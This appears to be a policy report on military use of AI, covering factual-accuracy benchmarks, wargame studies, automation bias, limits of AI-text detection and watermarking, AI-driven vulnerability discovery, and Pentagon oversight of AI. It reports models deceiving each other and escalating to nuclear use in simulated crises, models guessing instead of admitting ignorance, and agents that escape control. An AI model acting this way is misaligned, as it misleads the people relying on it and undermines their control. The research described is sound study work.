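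Artificial Analysis, whose general index was used earlier to compare American and Chinese models, runs a newer test called AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and there is no penalty for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in autumn 2026 with 44, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, 67 percent, so it must have answered about 24 percent of the questions wrongly (67 − 43). An earlier edition of the page gives the figures for GPT-5.5, released in April.

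| Model, at a high-effort setting | Results from | Right | Wrong | Declined or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

This is a large improvement in about five months, although the models come from different companies. Both still guessed far too often. When GPT-5.5 did not get the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86 percent of the time (37 of 43), and Fable 5.1 did so about 73 percent of the time (24 of 33).

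A more capable model does not necessarily guess less. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate of such guessing, at 28 percent. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. By autumn 2026 a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question it could not answer correctly. Those questions probably made up most of the test. A commander therefore needs to know both how often a model guesses and how often it gives a useful answer.

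These figures don't measure how often models make errors in intelligence work. The questions are deliberately hard, and the models answer from memory, whereas the analyst in the ship case had documents. A model usually makes fewer factual mistakes when given the relevant text, but it may still draw the wrong conclusion from that text, as seems to have happened with the ship.

When analysts are looking for something rare, even a model with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear parts, and that a model flags 95 percent of those ships and 1 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 ships, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9 percent of its warnings are true. Such a model would help analysts decide which ships to examine more closely, but its warning alone would not justify boarding one.

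### Simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested what models would do if they made the decisions themselves. The researchers simulated eight fictional countries, each governed by a copy of the same model. On each of 14 turns, each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a "base" version of GPT-4 without the later training in how to respond to users. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither.

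All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to build up arms, though nuclear strikes were rare. The base version of GPT-4 was the most violent. This suggests that later training makes a considerable difference, and is a reason to be careful if an army asks a supplier to remove some of it. But no people played the game, so the results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

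For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations simulate teams in the same crisis. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. In the discussions the models wrote, the players agreed far too easily, so a commander using such a model to rehearse a debate among advisers would hear much less disagreement than in a real meeting.

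Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. The models often deceived each other about their intentions, and none chose any of the eight concessions the game offered.

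Much of this alarming behavior may come from how the game was set up. Payne started each match in a nuclear crisis and included accidents that made some actions more violent than the ones the model chose. He also had no human players for comparison. Reid Pauly, a political scientist who studied the records of American wargames from the Cold War, found that the officials who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that people might have shown more restraint in Payne's games, but the two sets of games were too different to be sure.

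Payne's result for GPT-5.2 may matter more to a military buyer. The model was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when the game had a deadline. If a deadline alone can change a model's behaviour that much, testing it only in calm conditions will reveal little about how it behaves in a crisis.

All three experiments gave the models a job that no army is known to have given them. The Pentagon uses language models to find information, summarise it and propose options, and a commander can reject a proposal. There is also no reason to expect a model to respond to a simulated city as it would to a real one, and its training text includes a lot of war fiction in which missiles are fired. A more relevant experiment would put a group of officers through the same crisis, half with a model as an adviser and half with only their usual staff, and compare their decisions.

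### What a person adds by approving

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the argument about slow adoption, and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from a supposed AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little more trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

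Horowitz and Kahn's subjects were members of the public, so the results are only indirect evidence about officers. But they suggest that a short course could move someone from distrust to overconfidence. This is a particular concern for the Pentagon, which gave AI tools to a very large number of beginners within a year.

Professional training doesn't remove the bias. In a 1998 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave experienced airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed nothing wrong. About two-thirds later remembered another sign of fire that had never appeared. An analyst who reads a chatbot's conclusion before the documents may similarly see support for it that isn't there.

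Deadly errors in military software predate language models. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. A person approved the shot but had almost no way of knowing that the software was wrong.

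Experiments on chatbot users show a similar pattern. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender", in which people rely on an AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. In one experiment, by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, access to a chatbot raised people's accuracy on reasoning problems by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 when the chatbot was wrong. On those figures, a chatbot that is usually right improves the average answer. The danger is that people also adopt its mistakes, including some they would not have made on their own.

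Speed makes it harder to check targets carefully. If each check takes half an hour, checking the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day of the war in Iran would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working one 12-hour shift each. That is about twice the size of the 20-person targeting cell that the Army tested in its exercises. Planners may have checked many of that day's targets before the war, but they can't do that with targets that a system finds during the fighting. Either more people have to check those targets or each check has to be shorter.

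People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search luggage X-rays for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If officers checking target lists missed errors at the same rates, a model that is wrong about 10 percent of targets would leave 1.6 percent wrong after the check, and one that is wrong about 1 percent would leave 0.3 percent. Cutting the model's errors tenfold would therefore cut the errors in the final list only about fivefold.

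Having a human decide is a weak safeguard unless that person has time, access to the original evidence and a real chance to say no. One of CNN's sources said there is "no real guidance" on how human involvement in AI targeting will prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

### People make these mistakes too

A supporter of faster development can point out that all this compares the models with perfection, and that human analysts make mistakes too. One of those mistakes closely resembles the case of the ship. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none.

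The *Yinhe* case shows that a false report about a Chinese ship is not in itself evidence that AI makes intelligence worse. But one of CNN's sources on the 2026 case said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The two governments had weeks to argue about the *Yinhe* and arrange an inspection, while in 2026, according to the sources, officials found the mistake only shortly before the boarding.

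In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts were good at telling which events would happen, and when their stated probabilities were off, they were usually too cautious. Language models, by contrast, tend to overestimate the chance that they are right. But the study covered forecasting, not identifying cargo, so it does not show whether a commander should trust an analyst or a model to read a manifest.

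The other part of the reply is that newer models make fewer mistakes, so a pause would leave soldiers using worse models for longer. The factual tests partly support this. Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers was 13 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5's. About 10 of those points came from answering more questions correctly and only 3 from declining more often. If answering more questions correctly depends on training more powerful models, a pause would delay most of this kind of improvement.

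An analyst with an older model can often use a database or search tool to find knowledge the model lacks. A developer can also make a fairly weak model admit ignorance, as the low guessing rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku shows. The 2023 letter would have allowed that kind of work. A pause would probably hold back reliability more in tasks that need long chains of reasoning, where looking up facts and admitting ignorance are not enough.

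The Pentagon could test the claim that AI reduces errors by using old cases in which investigators later established the truth, such as ships that inspectors eventually searched. It would give the same evidence to analysts alone, to a model alone, and to analysts using the model. Graders who did not know which group had written each answer would then count false alarms and missed threats separately, because boarding an innocent ship and letting a guilty one pass have very different consequences. Adding a group with an older model would show how much a pause might matter. The cases would have to be absent from the models' training text, or a model might reproduce the outcome from that text.

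Such a test would need about 1,500 cases in each group to show reliably that AI had cut the error rate from 5 percent to 3 percent, and more than 15,000 to show a cut from 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent. The errors that could start a war are presumably rarer still. The Pentagon could more easily measure how well people catch such errors by planting false reports in training exercises and counting how many get through, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. For example, an exercise could start with a chatbot's false claim about a ship and record how far it spreads before someone asks to see the manifest.

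## Whether detection tools can keep up with the threats

In 2023, Sherman and Martell proposed an alternative to a pause, which was to keep developing the models while building tools to detect the harm they caused. This works only if detection improves about as fast as the models. Breaking Defense reported that Martell admitted the Defense Department did not have the tools he was asking for at the outset.

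Detecting machine-made propaganda has gone very differently from finding weaknesses in computer networks. Someone who suspects a flaw in a program can usually prove it by making the program fail, but an ordinary sentence contains no proof of who wrote it.

### Classifiers, watermarks and signed records

A classifier is a program trained on many texts by people and many by language models to tell the two apart. It learns statistical differences between them, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it. Other detectors skip this training and measure the probability that a language model assigns to the text, which tends to be higher for machine-written text.

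Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that a trained classifier needs new training for each new model, and that detectors that need no training work best with access to the model that wrote the text. An army would rarely have access to a model that a foreign intelligence service keeps private. Classifier developers also usually lag behind new models, because they can't collect a model's writing until they can use the model.

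OpenAI released a classifier in January 2023 that, by the company's figures, caught 26 percent of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July, eleven weeks after Martell's speech, because it was too inaccurate. Newer classifiers generally do much better on text from well-known models, but they can fail on writers unlike those in their training data. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61 percent of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding foreign propaganda in English, because many innocent people also write English as a second language.

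A watermark is a pattern the developer deliberately adds to a model's text, so detecting it doesn't depend on differences that happen to exist. In a well-known method by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret rule uses the preceding word to put part of the vocabulary on a "green" list before the model picks each word. The software then makes the model more likely to pick green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

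If the green list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, a person who has never seen it will use about γT green words in a text of T words. For a text with g green words, the test is

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce, in standard deviations. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that 130 of 200 words are on the list. Chance would give about 100, so z is 30/√50, or about 4.2. A person would produce such a text by luck less than once in 50,000 tries. A post of 50 words would need 40 green words for the same score, so watermarks are much harder to detect in short posts than in long articles. In one test on news articles that Sadasivan and colleagues cite, the method caught 99.8 percent of machine-written texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human ones.

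A watermark helps only if the developer cooperates, and Sadasivan and colleagues note that every major developer would have to. Even a willing developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that the watermark stays, because users can alter the model. Since September 2025, China has required its public AI services to label what they generate, but its army is unlikely to label its propaganda.

Provenance tools, by contrast, help honest people prove where something came from. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It then signs the hash and a record of origin with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others have developed a common standard for these records, and in January 2025 the National Security Agency and allied agencies recommended that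 organisations consider using it.

The Pentagon could digitally sign its videos so that journalists could check whether a video of a general came from the department. However, most files have no signed record of their origin, and many websites remove it when someone uploads a picture, so a missing record is not evidence of forgery. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the content is true, since a soldier can photograph a staged massacre with a camera that signs its images, and a propagandist can put a false caption on a genuine photograph.

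### A limit on text detection

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any detector can do. They use a standard score called the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The limit is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2.

V is the total variation distance between human and machine writing. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between how often people would write a text in the set and how often the model would. V is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both.

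If a detector wrongly flags a share f of human texts, it can catch at most a share f + V of machine texts, because V is the largest possible gap between the two shares. Averaging this limit, capped at 1, over all values of f gives the formula. At V = 0.2, no detector can score above 0.68, and one that wrongly flags only 1 percent of human texts catches at most 21 percent of machine texts. Catching 90 percent at that error rate would require a V of at least 0.89.

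The formula is certain, but its importance depends on how V changes as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues expect V to shrink, and their estimates were lower for larger versions of GPT-2 than for smaller ones. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and they concede that V is extremely hard to measure for real text. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot also gives its writing distinctive patterns, such as overused words, which may raise V again. A watermark certainly raises V, because it is designed to make the model's writing differ from human writing.

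The main reply to this result is that investigators often have more than one text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the example of a Twitter account that may be a bot. Its posts come from the same source, so small differences between human and machine text add up across them. They show that if V is above zero, the best possible detector can reach any accuracy short of perfection with enough independent samples. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/V², so halving V requires about four times as many.

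Suppose a trait appears in 60 percent of a model's posts and 40 percent of people's posts. Judging a single post by that trait is wrong 40 percent of the time. In 100 independent posts from one account, the trait should appear about 60 times if a model writes them and 40 times if a person does, and a cut-off at 50 gives the wrong answer only about 2 percent of the time. With 200 posts, the error rate falls to about 0.2 percent.

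*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey that compares the two results, adds that longer texts also make detection easier. But an investigator would need more posts than the calculation suggests, because real posts are less independent than it assumes. An account tends to repeat itself, and a person may write some of its posts.

Chakraborty and colleagues' reply applies much better to a propaganda campaign than to a single forged message. In July 2025 the State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. With so few messages, a detector had little evidence to combine. Calling Rubio's office on a known number would have been more reliable than any analysis of the words.

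### Fifty thousand false alarms

A fairly good detector can be useless for searching an entire social network. If 1 percent of a million posts are machine-made, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written posts would flag 9,000 posts correctly and 49,500 incorrectly. About 85 percent of the flagged posts would be human-written.

| | Machine-made | Written by people |
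|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 |

Only 15 percent of the flagged posts are machine-made. For most of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1 percent of human posts. Searching for one suspicious ship among thousands poses the same problem, but an analyst who rereads a flagged post may still be unable to tell whether a machine wrote it.

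Detection works much better on accounts than on individual posts. If machines run 100 of 10,000 accounts and a detector is wrong about 0.2 percent of the time, it will find nearly all of the 100 and wrongly flag about 20 people.

A more basic difficulty is that machine-made text is becoming normal. If half of the million posts were machine-made, the same detector would give 450,000 correct alarms and 25,000 false ones, but most of the correct ones would be for posts by people who had used a chatbot to fix their grammar. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* cites the internet company Cloudflare as saying that AI now accounts for most web traffic and that only a minority of the bots are malicious. So many of the Pentagon's staff use GenAI.mil that a detector searching the department's email for machine-written text would flag many routine memos.

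Intelligence officers need to know who is behind an influence campaign, and investigators usually work that out from evidence other than the results of detection tools. In July 2024 the US Justice Department exposed a Russian network of 968 accounts on X, whose operators had used AI to create fake American users. The published evidence was mostly about web domains, email addresses and account registrations. AI companies can also see who is using their models, and OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on influence campaigns it found among its users. But a company cannot monitor how people use a model they have downloaded.

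A development pause would not have helped much either. The models of 2023 could already write convincing posts, and people who had downloaded open models would have kept them. A pause would have given detector makers time to catch up with existing models, but the limit and the false alarms would have remained.

### What the Pentagon built and bought

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called Media Forensics in 2016, long before ChatGPT, to detect fake images and video. Researchers looked for three kinds of evidence: traces of tampering in the pixels, violations of physics such as shadows falling the wrong way, and contradictions with known facts, such as sunshine in a picture supposedly taken during a storm.

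DARPA began a successor, Semantic Forensics, in 2020 to develop tools that could detect fakes, identify their source and judge whether somebody had made them to do harm. One early example of a fake was a generated face with mismatched earrings, a mistake that newer generators rarely make. In 2021 the chip company Nvidia gave researchers in the programme images from a new generator before releasing it, so that they could test their detectors. Other developers could do the same, which would delay a release by weeks at most.

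In 2024, DARPA began handing over its work on detecting fakes by publishing a catalogue of the tools and inviting outside researchers to compete at detection. The work produced useful software and a community of specialists, but much less public evidence of how well the tools work for the soldiers or analysts who might use them.

In December 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, gave the company Hive a two-year, $2.4 million contract to detect AI-generated video, images and audio. Researchers at the University of Chicago had found that Hive's detector could tell human art from AI art about 98 percent of the time. That accuracy may not carry over to shaky battlefield footage, which is quite different from art.

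The Pentagon's four 2025 agreements with makers of generative models have a combined ceiling more than 300 times the value of Hive's detection contract. The comparison is rough because the department may never spend that much, and it leaves out what DARPA had already spent on detection. Still, the Pentagon seems to have bought detection tools with far less urgency than generative models.

Detectors tend to do much worse on real-world deepfakes than in laboratory tests. In 2020 Facebook published the results of a contest with more than 2,000 entrants. The best program on the public test videos was 83 percent accurate, but the winner on videos the contestants had not seen was only 65 percent accurate. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues, tested detectors on fakes that people had shared online in 2024. The AUROC of leading free detectors, a measure of how well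 they separate fakes from real media, was about 50 percent lower for video than on older tests, and 45 to 48 percent lower for images and audio. The best commercial detectors did better, with accuracy of about 78 percent on video, 82 percent on images and 89 percent on audio, but were still worse than human forensic specialists.

These results are at least partly out of date, because both detectors and generators have improved since 2024. The gap between scores on the contest videos and on the unseen videos is probably a better guide than any single score, because an adversary's next fake will also be new to the detector.

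Fakes have sometimes been exposed without detection tools. On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped. The local fire department announced that there had been no explosion, and the market recovered within minutes. This picture was easy to disprove because the supposed explosion was in a busy suburb of Washington. It would be harder to disprove a picture of a strike on a remote village during fighting there.

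### The offices that tracked foreign influence

If people trace campaigns mostly by ordinary investigation, the number of investigators matters at least as much as the software. The US government cut several of the offices that did this work in 2025:

- In February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force.
- The same month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave.
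- In April Rubio closed the State Department office that had taken over the work of the Global Engagement Center, which Congress had let expire in December 2024.
- In August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would reduce the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its main functions elsewhere.

Rubio said his office and its predecessor had spent millions of dollars to silence Americans. Bondi said she wanted to free resources for more pressing work and prevent abuses by prosecutors. Complaints about censorship deserve a serious answer. An office that tells companies which posts look foreign can easily flag an American's honest opinion, and a detector with many false alarms would make such mistakes more common. But the government could have limited what the offices did with their findings while keeping the people who traced foreign operators.

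The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies presumably still watch foreign propagandists, but the government had fewer people to warn the public just as AI made propaganda campaigns cheaper to run. Officials had promised in 2023 that detection would make up for the risks of continued development, but the government instead cut some of its capacity to detect propaganda.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

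Cyber defenders have gained much more from new models. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton succeeded Skinner as head of the Defense Information Systems Agency and also commands the Pentagon's cyber defence. He told a conference on 10 September 2026 that zero-day vulnerabilities had multiplied "by a factor of ten", according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026). A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. Stanton was talking about software in general, not only the Pentagon's, and the article gives no starting date or source for the figure.

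The figure is alarming, but most of these flaws had probably been in the software for years before anyone found them. Defenders who find a flaw before attackers do can repair it, so whether a rise in discoveries is good or bad depends on who makes them.

Stanton also worried about small flaws. Security teams used to fix the most dangerous ones and leave the rest for later, but an attacker with AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. He said the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades. Small Wars Journal (2026) predicts that the result will be constant low-level intrusion into military networks and logistics rather than a single decisive strike.

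Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind much of this concern, in April 2026. It can find zero-days and write code to exploit them without human help. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected companies through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May.

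Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Mythos reported 23,019 problems and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed more than 90 percent, or over 1,570 real flaws. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it makes Mythos, but outside programmers can test the reported flaws themselves. These alarms are therefore far more useful than those of a text detector that is wrong 85 percent of the time.

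Repairing the flaws takes longer than finding them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and Anthropic says they have become a bottleneck even when they receive detailed reports. One flaw, in a security library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, could have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the library, but each device remains exposed to the flaw until it gets the new version.

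### Mythos and the National Security Agency

American intelligence agencies also tried Mythos on classified systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) cited an unnamed official who confirmed that the tests had found flaws. But the same official said that finding certain flaws within hours did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). Warner therefore probably overstated the result. Finding real flaws in secret networks within hours is still remarkable, and it is much better for the networks'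 owners to learn of them from a friendly test.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made the agency's access to Mythos uncertain for a while. Reuters cites a New York Times report from June that the agency had lost access. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by August it was using versions of the model on an "experimental" basis to test the military's defences and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. CISA was also scanning government code with Mythos, according to unnamed sources in The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

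A senior official who had recently left told the newspaper that shutting off Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Stanley later used the same phrase to argue against a slowdown, but it fits this case better because the agency would have lost a tool it was already using.

The agency's two uses of Mythos also conflict. If the agency finds a flaw in a program that both the Pentagon and the Chinese army use, it can tell the maker and protect all the program's users, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The US government has had a formal process for making this choice for years, but a model that finds thousands of flaws would give officials far more cases to consider.

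### Does defence need the newest models?

In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift a recent order requiring Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had complied by switching the models off for everyone, and the experts said the order deprived defenders of some of their best tools. But they also wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws and "not uniquely good", and many of them said they regularly used other models, including open ones.

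If they are right, the Pentagon could do much of its repair work during a pause with models it already has. Many known intrusions have not required new flaws. American and allied agencies reported in August 2025 that the Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon, who had broken into telephone companies around the world, had succeeded with publicly known flaws, one of them from 2018. The agencies had seen no use of previously unknown flaws. The victims could have stopped those attacks without a newer language model by installing repairs that already existed.

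The best counterargument is that attackers will improve too. In tests on browser software by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models. While that gap lasts, defenders with the best models can find and repair flaws that most attackers cannot exploit. If an American pause outlasts the American lead in cyber capabilities, which is perhaps four to seven months, attackers may find the next flaws first.

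The value of a head start depends on how fast programmers repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find 6,000 serious flaws and programmers repair 1,000 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after four months, 2,000 flaws are still open, but after six months none are. An American pause would not change when Chinese attackers caught up with the existing model, except by leaving them less to copy. A pause by both countries could delay that, and would give programmers time to finish the repairs before a better model found more flaws. The need for cyber defence is therefore a good argument against a long pause by one country alone, but also a reason for both countries to pause together.

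Anthropic's handling of Mythos suggests another option. The company did not pause any training, but it delayed the finished model's public release to give defenders a head start. This works as long as no one else releases an equally capable model. In August the administration told the leading companies that it would review new models to make sure they could not break into classified systems. But the review exempts open models, including many Chinese ones, and an executive told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

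### Agents on the Pentagon's networks

Defenders have to notice intruders as well as find flaws. Detecting intruders has the same problem with false alarms as the search for machine-written posts. If a large network records 100 million events a day, a detector that wrongly flags only one harmless event in 10,000 will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, far more than a small team can investigate.

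AI agents could greatly improve detection, since they can investigate every alarm and pass the few suspicious ones to a person. The Army's cyber command has set up a task force to build agents for the Pentagon's network, and in August the Army asked companies for more under Project Griffin. An agent that reads logs may not need the newest model, but one that has to counter another agent in real time might.

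Harper (2026) reports in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* that Stanton told another conference in November that the Pentagon has to run cyber defence "agentically" or fall behind its attackers. He called the Hugging Face break-in "eye-opening". But he saw no need for separate defences against commercial models that escape control, since the same measures keep out an AI system whether or not anyone meant it to attack.

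Many of those measures have little to do with language models. The Pentagon wants to reach a basic level of "zero trust" by the end of September 2027. A zero-trust network checks the user and device behind every request for data, and is divided into small zones so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the next. Stanton said such a network is hard to run and that the department has to train people for it.

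Stanton also wants the Pentagon to simplify and standardise its networks before it lets software change their settings automatically. In September he described an infantryman under fire whose radio depends on the network. An AI agent that changed a setting to shut out an intruder might also cut off the radio. Stanton said he would not allow an agent on his network if its operators did not understand what it was doing. He suggested trying such changes first on a digital twin, a software copy of the network, but the Pentagon could build a reliable one only if it had an accurate record of what its networks contain.

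## What defence priorities do to safety work

Stanton, a military customer, is asking for safer AI when he refuses to run an agent that its operators don't understand. Many people fear that armed forces in a hurry will instead make AI less safe. They worry that the Pentagon will skimp on checking the models it uses, and that developers who want its business or fear a foreign rival will spend less on keeping their models under control.

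### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition might make developers careless. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

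Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0, and its rival has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of zero. The rival scores 0.8, so the leader can raise its own safety level to just under 0.2 and still win. At that level, the chance of disaster is about 80 percent. If the rival's capability were only 0.4, the leader could raise its safety level to just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 40 percent.

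Both sides of the dispute can use this result. A leader with no rival would choose a safety level of 1, so in the model all the danger comes from competition. But a leader also chooses more safety when its lead is larger, which counts against a pause by one country that lets its rival catch up. The model leaves out research that makes safety easier to achieve, which is what Amodei wants extra time for.

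The example also assumes that the rival would risk anything to avoid losing. Armstrong and his co-authors give each team a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team's does, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so a team that is behind loses nothing by dropping every precaution.

With less enmity, the follower has a reason to hold back. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so its average payoff from winning is also below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is s(1 − e), where e is enmity. It therefore has no reason to compete as long as s is at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4, the same gain as doubling the lead. Trump's description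 of a race with one winner and one loser is close to an enmity of 1. Talks with Beijing could make AI safer by reducing enmity, even if they never produced a pause.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and all teams know each other's capabilities, the risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

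Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also make disaster more likely. With two teams and capabilities that range from 0 to 2, the calculated chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability (including their own), 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows it has to cut corners. Inspections could therefore increase the danger by revealing how close the race is. But inspectors could also enforce an agreement that keeps both teams cautious, and the calculation assumes that no such agreement exists.

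These percentages are not forecasts. They come from a model built on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. A commenter on the LessWrong page *AI arms race* suggested that teams might need to be safe in some respects for their systems to work in the real world. If that is right, some safety work raises a team's score, and an army that checks what it buys would reward that work.

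### Three people for ten posts

The best public evidence on how well the Pentagon checks its AI comes from the federal watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is about "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A deputy secretary of defense set out six basic tenets in 2021, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. The Pentagon's stated aim was to speed up adoption, reasoning that people start using a system sooner if they trust it.

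Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete by April 2026. As of February, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts. The Pentagon had authorised all ten in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

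The restructuring began in August 2025, when the Pentagon made the CDAO report to the research and engineering chief instead of the deputy secretary. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change was an opportunity "to move much more quickly". It may speed up delivery, but it also gave officials a reason not to hire people to check the office's work.

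The division has three employees, and the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Those figures exaggerate the problem, because the division mostly writes guidance and tools that the services and agencies are supposed to apply to their own projects. The services and agencies were meant to take their questions to the Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others were doing while it built its own system of oversight.

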